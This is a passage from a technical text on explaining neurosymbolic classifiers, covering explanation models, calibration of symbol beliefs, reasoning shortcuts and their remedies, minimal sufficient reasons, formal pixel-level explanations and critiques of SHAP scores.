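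On the neural route, the prediction model returns an output without constructing a world, and the explanation model then searches for a world that fits that output. Nothing shows that the prediction model used that world or anything equivalent to it.

The returned world can lead a user to attribute an error to the wrong model. Suppose the images show a 5 and an 8, and the perception network gives each correct digit a probability of 0.99, but the prediction model wrongly outputs 12. If the most probable alternative is a 7 for the second image, at 0.005, the explanation model should return (5, 7). A user would conclude that the perception network misread the 8, although it read both digits correctly. One warning sign is that (5, 7) is about 200 times less probable than (5, 8), the most probable world overall. Such cases may be common in long sums, where A-NeSI's neural route was much less accurate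 than its symbolic route.

A developer can partly test the prediction model by giving it a belief that assigns probability 1 to the returned world. If the model's output changes, it does not follow the rules even in this simple case. If the output stays the same, the model can add these two digits, but it may have computed its original output in another way.

If (5, 7) passes the optimality check, it is the most likely pair of digits with the sum 12, given the belief and the rules, whichever network chose 12. Defenders of the neural route can point to this. It is enough for a user who wants to know which digits would support the output, but it does not help someone who wants to find out why the system made a mistake.

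For that purpose, the symbolic route is the better choice. Van Krieken and colleagues state in the A-NeSI paper that neural prediction cannot outperform symbolic prediction in the tasks they studied, so accuracy is no reason to avoid the symbolic route. But the explanation model adds nothing on that route, because a user can read the world directly from the belief. The model is useful mainly for outputs chosen in some other way, which are the ones where faithfulness is in doubt.

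### Calibration and unfamiliar beliefs

All the checks so far take the belief as given. A belief is calibrated if the values it assigns a probability of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Testing this requires labels for the symbols in a sample of inputs. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gaps between probability and accuracy.

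A model with a low average error can still have large errors at some confidence levels. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) compared neurosymbolic and purely neural models that count the 3s and 4s in a set of images. Their average errors were mostly similar, but the largest error at any confidence level tended to be worse for the neurosymbolic models.

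The posterior shares need a separate test because they rely on an independence assumption, and a smudged scan can cause errors in several digits at once. If the shares are accurate, about 80% of returned worlds with a share of about 0.8 and a correct output should be true.

Training on outputs gives little reason to expect this. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) explains that the probability of the correct output does not depend on how the belief divides probability among the consistent worlds. The posterior shares are this division, so the training labels do not determine them.

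The independence assumption makes this problem worse. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) cites a proof that the assumption biases classifiers towards overconfidence when evidence is lacking. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* gives an example in which two images each show a 0 or a 1, and the output is whether they differ. If the belief gives both values of each digit a probability of 0.5, "different" has a probability of only 0.5. Under the assumption, training can raise this to 1 only by making the network certain of (0, 1) or certain of (1, 0). Whichever world the network is certain of then has a posterior share of 100%, even if it is false.

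van Krieken and colleagues measured the effect on a version of digit addition in which the sums do not settle what the digits are. DeepProbLog got 98% of the outputs right but only 43% of the symbols, with a calibration error of 69 percentage points. Their diffusion model, which drops the independence assumption, got 99% of the outputs and 71% of the symbols right in its best-calibrated version, with an error of about 5 points. On sums of a kind absent from training, the errors were 87 and 11 points.

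A trained explanation model can also fail because a belief is unlike those in its training data. For example, a blurred scan might make all thirty digits uncertain at once. A-NeSI draws training beliefs from a separate distribution for each symbol, so if most draws are confident, it will rarely produce such a case. The path-planning system used a more extreme prior, whose draws almost always gave nearly all the probability to a single cost, so an explanation model's training data would hardly ever include a tile of uncertain cost.

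This check needs no labels. The developer draws worlds from the new belief and compares the two models' joint estimate, q(w, y | P), with the exact p(w | P), as the training loss does. If the gaps are much larger than they were at the end of training, the explainer is unreliable for this belief. For improbable outputs, comparing the estimates on the returned world and its runners-up is better.

### What researchers have measured

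The A-NeSI paper does not report how often the explanation model's worlds were consistent, optimal or true, and it leaves the helpfulness of its explanations to future work. For addition, these rates would take little work to measure, because MNIST has a label for every digit and the exact optimum is easy to compute. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* also compares its method with A-NeSI only on outputs.

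In a later study, *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) report how often DeepProbLog's single predicted world matched the true one in every symbol. They do not score A-NeSI's worlds.

| Task | Output correct | World correct |
|---|---|---|
| Number of symptoms on a chest X-ray | 72% | 47% |
| Object class from visual attributes | 80% | 43% |
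| Restaurant rating from four aspects of a review | 58% | 18% |
| Digit sums that leave the digits ambiguous | 72% | 13% |

For about a quarter of the X-rays, DeepProbLog counted the symptoms correctly but listed the wrong ones, even though the training data for the first three tasks included labels for the symbols. DeepProbLog computes its probabilities exactly, so approximate inference did not cause these errors. An explanation model that used the same beliefs would have the same problem and could add errors of its own.

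Bortolotti and colleagues respond with COCOCO, a method that returns a set of worlds. It uses labelled examples to measure how improbable the true symbol values tend to be under the belief, then sets a threshold low enough for the set to include the true world at a chosen rate. This technique, called conformal prediction, works even if the belief is badly calibrated, but the new inputs must resemble the labelled ones. The guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each one. COCOCO also builds a similar set of outputs and removes every world whose output is not in that set.

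For the X-rays, this last step reduced the average set from 5.3 worlds to 2.9, but the sets included the true world 83% of the time, down from 91%. For the ambiguous digit sums, the set shrank from all 100 possible pairs to about 12. A set of 12 pairs explains little, but it shows uncertainty that a single confident world would hide. A variant lets the user limit the set size in advance. With at most five worlds and two outputs per X-ray, the sets contained 3.6 worlds on average and included the true one 89% of the time.

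## Testing whether the symbols mean what their names say

Suppose a road-scene image shows a pedestrian on the crossing and no traffic light. The perception network gives "red light" a probability of 0.98 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.03, and the classifier outputs "stop". The most likely world consistent with this output is "red light, no pedestrian", with a posterior share of about 97%. This explanation is faithful to the classifier, which did compute "stop" from "red light", but it is wrong about both the light and the pedestrian.

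The case is adapted from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this problem. Consistency, optimality and posterior share depend only on the belief and the rules, so they cannot reveal the error. Accuracy on the outputs cannot reveal it either, because a network that treats pedestrians as red lights can get every "stop" and "go" right. The training images come with these labels but usually without labels for the symbols. A symbol in an ordinary logic program means whatever the programmer intends, but in a neurosymbolic classifier its meaning depends on what the network has learned to detect, which may not match the name.

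### Relabellings that keep every output

Let w be the true world behind an image, and let α(w) be the world that the system reports for it. The function α is a relabelling of worlds. It is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one world but leaves every training output unchanged:

α(w) ≠ w for some world w, and c(α(w)) = c(w) for every world w in the training data

Swapping red lights and pedestrians meets both conditions.

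| In the image | In the reported world | Output from either |
|---|---|---|
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | stop |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | stop |
| Both | Both | stop |
| Neither | Neither | go |

More training images would not help, because the table already covers every possible world. Someone who needs only the outputs can ignore the swap as long as the rules stay the same, but the outputs can become wrong when a developer reuses the network with other rules. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an autonomous ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. With the swapped symbols, the ambulance would drive on when pedestrians are on the road.

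If the network looks at the whole image at once and the training data include every world, a relabelling can turn each world into any world with the same output. M worlds that share an output therefore allow Mᴹ relabellings. In the road scene, three worlds give "stop" and one gives "go", so there are 3³ × 1¹ = 27 relabellings. One is the correct reading and the other 26 are shortcuts. In digit addition, the ten pairs that add up to 9 would alone allow 10¹⁰ relabellings.

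Digit-addition systems usually avoid most of these shortcuts by applying the same network to each image separately. A relabelling then has to treat every 3 alike, wherever it appears. Which shortcuts remain depends on the training examples. If these include only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network can read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and still get both sums right, as 3 + 6 and 1 + 4. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because 5 + 5 fixes the value of 5, the sums containing 5 then fix 4 and 3, and 3 + 2 fixes 2. Training on all pairs of digits also rules out shortcuts, because the sum of two equal digits determines the digit.

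A-NeSI's addition task is therefore a favourable case for its explanation model, but its Sudoku task is not. The Sudoku output records only which cells match, so it stays the same if the network classifies every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1, or permutes the digits in any other way. Nine digits have 9! = 362,880 permutations, and all but the correct one are shortcuts. An explanation model for Sudoku could return a grid that passes every numerical check even though every digit is wrong.

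### The XOR experiment

*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* reports how often a network learns a shortcut in a task that has exactly one. Each input is a pair of MNIST images, each showing a 0 or a 1. The output is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Swapping 0 and 1 in both images never changes the output.

van Krieken and his co-authors trained the same kind of network 20 times, with labels for the outputs only. All 20 runs learned the outputs, but 11 had swapped 0 and 1. The average accuracy on the digits was 45%, although no single network was right about half the time. Nine networks read nearly all the digits correctly, and eleven read nearly all of them wrongly and with high confidence.

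Since the data do not favour either reading, the probabilities for a 1 followed by a 0 should be 0.5 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0, 1). A network with independent symbols cannot assign these probabilities. To leave each digit undecided, it has to give both values a probability of 0.5, and multiplying these gives every world a probability of 0.25.

| World | Output | Honest belief | Independent symbols at 0.5 each |
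|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Half of the probability falls on the wrong output, so training makes the network certain of one reading, though which one is random. The road-scene classifier has the same problem. If it gave "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each for an image of a lone pedestrian, the probability of "neither", and therefore of the output "go", would be 0.25.

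### The general result and a dispute about it

The same paper proves that such failures are typical for models with independent yes/no symbols. The proof assumes that each image determines its true world and that each world determines its output. It also allows the network to compute any function of the image, so the result applies to larger networks too.

The correct reading and the shortcuts each turn a true world into some world, and the paper calls the set of all these worlds the confusion set. A model with independent symbols can spread its probability over all the readings and still get every output right only if, in each confusion set, some symbols have fixed values, the others are completely free, and every combination of the free values gives the correct output. This is because independent symbols combine freely. If (0, 1) and (1, 0) both have positive probability, each digit can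 be 0 or 1, so (0, 0) and (1, 1) have positive probability too.

The parked car from an earlier section can meet this condition because the rules never use the direction it faces. Symbols that affect the output rarely meet it. Under a stronger version of the theorem, a model can express every possible weighting of the readings, rather than just one, if and only if each confusion set contains either a single world or two worlds that differ in one symbol.

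If the image does not determine the world, for example because a lorry hides part of the crossing, treating the symbols as independent can misrepresent the uncertainty even without a shortcut.

In *Independence is not an issue in neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Faronius and Dos Martires disputed the importance of treating symbols as independent, arguing that earlier work by van Krieken and others had studied an atypical setting. Their test also used pairs of 0s and 1s, but the output was whether at least one digit was a 0. A network with independent symbols learned the digits. A more expressive network, which gave a separate probability to each of the four worlds, learned the outputs but not the digits.

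*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* replies that this task has no shortcut for independent models. The output "no 0" occurs only with two 1s, so these examples teach the network to recognise a 1, and the mixed pairs then teach it to recognise a 0. The test therefore could not show the harm that the theorem describes. The paper compares several models on both tasks, including some trained with a different loss that rewards spreading probability evenly over the consistent worlds. All the models in its table got at least 99.7% of the outputs right.

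| Model | Loss | Digits correct, "at least one 0" | Calibration error, "at least one 0" | Calibration error, XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent symbols | Usual | 99.9% | 0.2 points | 55.0 points |
| Four worlds at once | Usual | 69.3% | 29.7 points | 45.0 points |
| Four worlds at once | Even spread | 75.7% | 0.8 points | 6.6 points |
| One digit after the other | Usual | 99.9% | 0.1 points | 55.0 points |
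| One digit after the other | Even spread | 88.8% | 15.0 points | 10.2 points |

No model did well in every column. A model without the independence assumption can express the ambiguity, but on XOR the networks did so only with the even-spread loss. When there was no ambiguity, that loss hurt digit learning or helped it little. A developer therefore needs to know whether a task has shortcuts before choosing a model, because Faronius and Dos Martires are right about tasks without them, while the theorem applies to tasks that have them.

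The reply also concedes that languages such as DeepProbLog can represent dependent symbols if the programmer adds more random facts to the program. But the program then no longer assumes that the original symbols are independent, and the standard benchmarks use fixed programs without these extra facts.

### Finding shortcuts

The most direct test is to label the symbols in a small sample of images and compare the labels with the reported worlds. A table of true against reported values for each symbol shows whether errors are random or follow a pattern, such as pedestrians being reported as red lights. The sample needs images with only a red light or only a pedestrian, because images with both or neither cannot reveal this swap. The sample must also be large enough to include rare cases. If a shortcut affects 5% of images, a random sample of 60 has about a 5% chance of containing no affected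 images.

Marconato and colleagues also describe a measure of collapse, the proportion of possible worlds that the network never reports. It can detect a network that reports every pedestrian as a red light, but not one that consistently swaps 0 and 1, because that network still reports every world.

Without labels, a developer can train several networks and compare their symbols. If the task has no shortcuts, all networks that fit the outputs perfectly must agree, so disagreement between such networks shows that the task has a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence, because networks can agree by chance. At the rates in the XOR experiment, two networks would agree about half the time, and five would all agree about 7% of the time. Training may also favour one shortcut so strongly that every network learns it.

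Other methods examine the rules before training. The program countrss uses the rules and the worlds in the training data to estimate the number of shortcuts. It represents a relabelling as a table of zeros and ones, writes the conditions on it as a logical formula, and uses an approximate counter to estimate how many tables satisfy the formula. To keep the formula manageable, it assumes that the network processes each object separately.

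A count of zero gives a strong guarantee for systems that use weighted model counting, such as DeepProbLog. If the two assumptions of the independence theorem hold, any network of the assumed design that fits the output distribution perfectly must have learned the correct symbols. The guarantee does not cover a network that fits only 98% of the outputs.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proposes a test for whether a task has any shortcuts. The test treats the meaning of each network output as an unknown and the training examples as constraints. A solver then looks for a solution other than the intended one, and if there is none, the task has no shortcuts.

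In their introductory example, the images show the digits 0 to 3, and the only training sums are 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Eight ways of naming the digits fit these sums, even if every digit must have a different name. Telling the network which digit is the 1 leaves two, and also telling it which is the 0 leaves one. Trying every swap of two names would not be a sufficient test. If the rules require only that each of three digits is one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2, every swap breaks a rule, but reading 0, 1, 2 as 1, 2, 0 does not.

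Takemura and colleagues applied the test to eight benchmark tasks, including these five:

| Task | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if all names must differ |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two digits | 1 | 1 |
| Four sums of digits from 0 to 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Selected sums of digits from 0 to 9 | 35 | 1 |
| Kandinsky, a task about patterns of shapes | At least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA, a driving task | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 |

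The last column can be too optimistic, because ordinary training does not force a network to give different digits different names. In the second task, the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network can read both 2 and 4 as 3, and 3 as 2, and still get 5 and 6 for the last two sums. The counts for shapes and driving may be too pessimistic, because Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight artificial examples for each of these tasks, and a full training set could exclude more readings.

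They prove that the problem is hard in the worst case, but none of their tests took much more than half a second. They also tested a repair method that fixes the meaning of one network output at a time until no shortcut remains. The digit tasks needed one or two fixes. The driving task BDD-OIA needed 21, one for each network output, so the rules saved no labelling effort there.

### Remedies that prevent shortcuts

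**Symbol labels** are the most direct remedy. The developer uses them to add a loss term that penalises wrong symbols during training. A network that has to label a pedestrian correctly can no longer output a red light instead, so the most likely world for the image at the start of this section becomes "pedestrian, no red light".

The labels are expensive, and in the worst case they must cover every combination of symbols, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations and still use a shortcut for the others. Twenty-one yes/no symbols have about two million combinations. A network that processes each object separately needs fewer labels, because a labelled 3 helps with every other 3. Developers can also get labels from a large vision-language model, but these models sometimes misidentify even basic properties. Labels don't guarantee correct worlds. DeepProbLog had symbol labels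 for the chest X-rays in the previous section and still got fewer than half of the worlds right.

**Several tasks that share symbols** can rule out shortcuts without symbol labels, because a relabelling has to preserve the outputs of all the tasks. Suppose the training pairs are again (4, 5) and (3, 2), and the network has to predict both their sum and whether the first digit is greater. The earlier shortcut fails because it reads (3, 2) as (1, 4), which reverses the comparison. Another shortcut, which reads (3, 2) as (4, 1) and (4, 5) as (3, 6), still gets both outputs right for both pairs.

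Marconato and colleagues recommend predicting the sum and the product instead, and write that this leaves only the correct reading. That is not quite right for these two pairs, because swapping 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 changes neither the sums nor the products. Predicting the comparison as well determines all four digits.

In the road scene, a second task could use the rule for ambulances, which in an emergency must stop only for pedestrians. An emergency image with a red light and no pedestrian has the label "go", which rules out the swap. This works if the network recognises pedestrians in the same way with and without an emergency. The second task requires a new set of output labels, and a natural task that removes every shortcut may be hard to find. When this approach succeeds, the user again sees the true world with a high posterior share.

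**Prototypes** need only a few labelled examples of each symbol value. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's 2025 method, the network turns each example into a list of numbers, and the average of the lists for each value is that value's prototype. The network classifies a new input by its distance from the prototypes. During training, it also has to classify the labelled examples correctly, which ties each prototype to its name.

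Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved that if a symbol's values form well-separated clusters, one labelled prototype per value can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full symbol labels. Handwritten digits plausibly form such clusters. Pedestrians are less likely to, because they can be near or far away, partly hidden, and in front of any background. In the survey's comparison, both prototypes and symbol labels prevented all shortcuts in tasks about digits and simple objects, but neither did so in BDD-OIA. A user may then see a world in which only some symbols are reliable, and be unable to tell which from the world alone.

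Less demanding remedies prevent only some shortcuts. Processing the two XOR images separately reduces the shortcuts from 15 to one. Requiring the network to reconstruct the images from the symbols stops it from reading a 3 and a 5 as the same digit, but not from swapping them. Reconstruction is also impractical for street scenes, because the symbols contain far too little information to reproduce an image.

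### Remedies that make the model uncertain

When labels or extra tasks are unavailable, a developer can train the model to be uncertain about the symbols that shortcuts affect. The shortcuts remain, but the model's belief now shows uncertainty about those symbols.

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) does this by averaging the beliefs of several perception networks, called an ensemble. Each network has to fit the outputs, but an extra loss term rewards it for disagreeing with the others about the symbols. In the road scene, one network might report every pedestrian as a red light, and another every red light as a pedestrian. For the image of a lone pedestrian, the average belief then gives "red light only" and "pedestrian only" 0.5 each, while the probability of "stop" is still 1. No shortcut affects green lights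 here, so the networks would agree about them and the average belief would stay confident.

Each network can treat the symbols as independent, but the networks' probabilities must be averaged for each world. Averaging each symbol's probability across networks and then multiplying the averages would bring back the 0.25 for "neither". According to the survey, five to ten networks are enough in practice, so the main drawback is having to train that many.

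Neurosymbolic diffusion models, introduced in the previous section, need only one network. They start with every symbol hidden and reveal the values over several steps. For the XOR images, the model could first reveal one digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then choose the other so that the digits differ. Each step can treat the symbols as independent, but later steps depend on the values already revealed. The model can therefore give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each and exclude the other two worlds. Its loss has one part for the hidden symbols, one for the outputs, and one that encourages uncertainty about the symbols.

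A simpler method works on a network that is already trained. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, average the probabilities it assigns over all reversible relabellings that preserve the outputs. If a network gives "red light only" a probability of 0.94 and "pedestrian only" 0.02, and swapping them preserves the outputs, averaging gives each 0.48. The probability of every output stays the same. The method also removes the confidence of a network that happened to learn the correct symbols, which is reasonable because the training outputs could not have shown that those symbols were correct.

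They compared these methods on a task in which the network classifies a digit from 0 to 5, but the training labels give only the digit's group, which is {0}, {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5}. The table shows the calibration error for the digits 1 to 5, which the labels don't identify individually.

| Method | Networks | Passes through the training data | Outputs correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
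| Ordinary network | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 58.8 points |
| BEARS, mild pressure to disagree | 5 | 20 | 99.7% | 10.2 points |
| BEARS, strong pressure to disagree | 5 | 20 | 67.8% | 18.5 points |
| Diffusion model | 1 | 4 | 99.3% | 4.9 points |
| Diffusion model, longer training | 1 | 40 | 99.7% | 2.1 points |
| Averaging over relabellings | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 1.3 points |

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf wrote their own versions of BEARS and the diffusion model, and they gave their own method the correct relabellings. The table therefore shows how much it helps to know the ambiguity in advance, but gives little evidence about larger tasks in which nobody has listed the relabellings. A wrong list can lower output accuracy, which fell to 83.5% when they also let the method exchange 0 with 1 and 2, although the calibration error remained low.

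A low calibration error does not by itself show that a method works. On a version of the XOR task, a network with independent symbols and the even-spread loss had a calibration error of only 1.6 points but got just 50% of the outputs right. It was well calibrated because it had learned nothing and gave every symbol a probability of 0.5.

None of these methods guarantees that the most likely world is true. For the lone pedestrian, "red light only" and "pedestrian only" now tie, and the program may return either. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf point out that looking only for the maximum hides the difference between a belief split this way and an overconfident one. A user can see the tie only if the explanation also includes the returned world's posterior share, now 50% instead of 97%, or the other world.

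The most likely world also becomes harder to compute, because its probability is no longer a simple product. For an ensemble, comparing only each network's most likely world can miss the most likely world overall. If one network gives worlds u and v probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives 0.6 to a third world and 0.4 to v, the average is highest for v, which neither network ranks first. For the diffusion model, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf estimated the belief from 1,000 random draws per image. With many uncertain symbols, 1,000 draws might never produce the same world twice.

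The uncertainty can also reduce the amount of labelling needed for prevention. In the BEARS paper, Marconato and colleagues use it to choose which symbols a person should label next. An ordinary network's confidence is little help with this choice, since it can be as high for swapped symbols as for correct ones. With BEARS, the person would label red lights and pedestrians but not green lights.

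## Finding which symbols were enough for the output

A most likely world gives every symbol a value, even symbols that made no difference to the output. Suppose a road-scene classifier outputs "stop" and its most likely world is "red light, no pedestrian". The red light alone guarantees the output, so it is a minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of values that guarantees the output whatever the other symbols are, but no longer does if any value is removed from the set.

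### Definition and computation

Let w be a world with output y, and let S be a set of symbols. S is sufficient if

c(w′) = y for every world w′ that gives the symbols in S the same values as w

A sufficient set S is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. In *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) give this definition for classifiers in general, using input features instead of symbols, and call such a set an "abductive explanation". That name is confusing here because finding a most likely world is also a form of abduction.

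To find a minimal sufficient reason, a program can start with all the values in the world and try to drop each in turn. For "red light, no pedestrian", it first lets the light take any value. The output could then be "go", so the program keeps "red light". Next it lets the pedestrian value vary. The output is still "stop" whether or not there is a pedestrian, so the program drops "no pedestrian". One pass is enough, because a value that was needed when more symbols were fixed is still needed when fewer are.

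Each test checks whether some world has the fixed values but a different output. A solver can do this without listing the worlds. The program gives it the rules and the claim that the output is not y as hard constraints, which must hold. It adds each value in the world as a soft constraint, which the solver may drop. These constraints can't all hold, because the world does produce y. A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a set of soft constraints that contradicts the hard ones, but would not if any soft constraint were removed from the set. The values in each MUS form a minimal sufficient reason for y.

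Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give an example with two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101. The classifier has to decide whether the first is greater, and correctly answers "no". Call the digits of the first number a₁, a₂, a₃ and those of the second b₁, b₂, b₃. The hard constraint is the opposite of the answer:

4a₁ + 2a₂ + a₃ > 4b₁ + 2b₂ + b₃

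The six soft constraints are the six digits. Two of them, a₁ = 0 and b₁ = 1, are enough for a contradiction. Four other minimal sets also work:

| Digits kept | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ = 0, b₁ = 1 | at most 3 | at least 4 |
| a₁ = 0, a₂ = 0, a₃ = 0 | 0 | at least 0 |
| a₁ = 0, a₂ = 0, b₃ = 1 | at most 1 | at least 1 |
| a₂ = 0, a₃ = 0, b₁ = 1 | at most 4 | at least 4 |
| a₂ = 0, b₁ = 1, b₃ = 1 | at most 5 | at least 5 |

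A program that tries to drop the digits from left to right returns the last row. Paul and colleagues use a solver that finds the smallest MUS, so they get the first row. Finding the smallest set is computationally harder, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that in earlier experiments it did not make explanations much shorter.

The middle digit of the second number, b₂, appears in none of the five sets, so it is irrelevant to this answer. Changing the answer requires changing at least one digit from every set, because any set left intact still guarantees "no". Changing a₁ and a₂ meets this condition and gives 110, which is greater than 101. Changing only a₁ leaves at least one set intact and gives 100, which is still smaller.

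### From symbols to pixels

The two leading digits explain the comparison, but not why the perception network read them as 0 and 1. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not explain how the network produced its symbols.

Paul and colleagues therefore add a second stage. For each symbol in the sufficient reason, a program looks for a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the network's prediction for that image, whatever the other pixels are. In the example, it examines the images of a₁ and b₁ and ignores the other four. The full explanation combines the pixel sets found for both images.

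To test whether a set of pixels is sufficient, they use Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks. A guarantee for every possible image also covers pixel patterns that nobody would write, so it can require many pixels. A distance-restricted explanation only has to hold for images within a chosen distance of the original and usually needs fewer pixels.

The order in which the program tries to drop pixels also affects which ones remain. If it starts at the top left, most of the remaining pixels will be near the bottom. Paul and colleagues first drop pixels that are dark or far from the centre, which makes the explanations look more like the digits. The resemblance therefore comes partly from the chosen order and is weak evidence that the network relies on the strokes. *FAME* (2026) proposes a method that does not need an order.

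The two-stage method requires independent inputs, meaning that the network reads each symbol from a separate image. This differs from the independence assumption, which concerns the symbols' probabilities. If a network reads both the light and the pedestrian from one street scene, the pixels that fix the light might also fix the pedestrian. Combining the pixels found for each symbol would still guarantee the output, but could include some that are not needed.

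Paul and colleagues state that, if the inputs are independent, minimal sets at both stages give a minimal overall explanation. This holds for symbols with two values, such as binary digits, but can fail for symbols with more than two. Suppose the output is whether a digit is at least 5, and the image shows an 8. If letting a certain pixel vary could only change the reading from 8 to 9, that pixel is needed to guarantee the 8 but not the output.

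### SHAP scores

Paul and colleagues compare their explanations with SHAP, a widely used method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. SHAP gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. It uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a payoff among players in game theory. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others vary. With n features, the score of feature i is

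φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], over all sets S that do not contain i

This is the average change in the expected output when feature i is revealed, over all orders of revealing the features.

In the scene with a red light and no pedestrian, "stop" counts as 1 and "go" as 0. If half of all scenes have a red light and half have a pedestrian, independently, the average output is 0.75. Revealing the red light first raises it to 1, a change of 0.25. Revealing the absence of a pedestrian first lowers it to 0.5, and the red light then adds 0.5. The light's score is the average of 0.25 and 0.5, or 0.375. The pedestrian's score is the average of −0.25 and 0, or −0.125. The scores add up to 0.25, the difference between the actual output and the average.

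The minimal sufficient reason omits the pedestrian, while SHAP gives the pedestrian's absence a negative score. The score is negative because the absence makes "stop" less likely on average, but the sufficient reason can omit it because it makes no difference once the light is red.

Computing exact scores requires evaluating every subset of features, so SHAP normally estimates the scores. Paul and colleagues apply a version called Kernel SHAP to the whole neurosymbolic system. It runs the system on many inputs with some features replaced, then fits a weighted linear model to the results.

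### The experiment

Paul and colleagues used three families of tasks. In the first, the classifier compares binary numbers with three or four digits each. In the second, it decides whether a string of six, eight or ten handwritten binary digits matches a pattern, such as starting with 1, then containing two consecutive 1s and ending with 0. In the third, a puzzle based on the game Pac-Man, it finds the length of an actor's shortest path to a flag on a 5×5 grid with eight ghosts to avoid.

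They built the neurosymbolic classifiers in Scallop and also trained a purely neural network for each task. They then compared five ways of producing explanations:

| Method | Average share of input pixels | Average time per explanation, by task |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages, pixels guaranteed for all images | 16% | 50 seconds to 8 minutes |
| Two stages, pixels guaranteed within a limited distance | 9% | 48 seconds to 10 minutes |
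| Two stages, SHAP for the pixels | 18% | 1 second |
| SHAP for the whole neurosymbolic system | 7% | 9 minutes to almost 21 hours |
| SHAP for the purely neural network | 60% | 4 seconds to 5 minutes |

In the path puzzle, the first stage kept about 18% of the cells on average, or between four and five of the 25. The task was to explain why the path is at least a certain length. The positions of the actor and the flag always matter for this, but a ghost matters only if removing it could make the path shorter. Explaining why the path is no longer than that would instead require the empty cells along it. In the pattern tasks, a single digit was sometimes enough. For example, if a string has to start with 1, an initial 0 rules out a match.

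SHAP applied to the whole system produced the smallest explanations, but they were spread over all the input images, including those that had no effect on the output. Paul and colleagues concluded that these explanations made no sense. The method was slowest on the path puzzle, whose image has 10,000 pixels, because every sample requires running both the network and the symbolic program. In a pattern task, SHAP applied to the purely neural network emphasised the first and last digits, although the first was irrelevant.

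They judged quality by looking at examples, without a user study. Their measurements don't show that formal pixel explanations are better than SHAP scores in general. All three two-stage methods ignore irrelevant images by design. The version with SHAP took a second, and its explanations were about as large as those of the fully guaranteed version. The clearest benefit came from the first stage, which uses only the rules.

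The division of labour also made the formal guarantees possible, because the digit networks in the neurosymbolic classifiers were small, with two hidden layers of ten units. The purely neural networks had layers of up to 7,500 units, too large for Marabou to explain in a reasonable time. They were also less accurate on the test data, at 89% to 99%, compared with at least 99.5% for the neurosymbolic classifiers.

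### What each explanation guarantees

| Explanation | Guarantee if computed exactly | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely world | The rules give the output, and no consistent world is more probable under the belief | Which values mattered |
| Minimal sufficient reason | The rules give the output whatever the other symbols are, and every listed value is needed | How probable the values are |
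| Sufficient pixels | The network reads the symbol the same way whatever the other pixels are | Whether that reading is correct |
| Distance-restricted pixels | The same, but only for images close to the original | Images further away |
| SHAP scores | The scores add up to the difference between the output and its average | Whether any set of features is sufficient |

The last row is disputed. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, construct cases in which SHAP gives a score of zero to the only feature that matters. In one, a model has two inputs that are each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on whether the second is 0 or 1. When both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees that the output is 1. But revealing the first input raises the average output from 0.75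 to 1 if it is revealed before the second, and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if it is revealed after. These changes cancel out, so the first input scores 0, while the second scores 0.25.

They propose setting v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and to 0 otherwise. The first input then scores 1 and the second scores 0. They tested both kinds of score on 11 datasets and report essentially no correlation between the resulting rankings, but the average similarity in their own figures ranges from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset about irises, where 1 means identical rankings. They also call a score misleading whenever it conflicts with sufficiency. Someone who wants to know what determined this particular output has reason to accept that standard, but it has no bearing on how a feature shifts the average output.

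### Larger networks and networks without symbols

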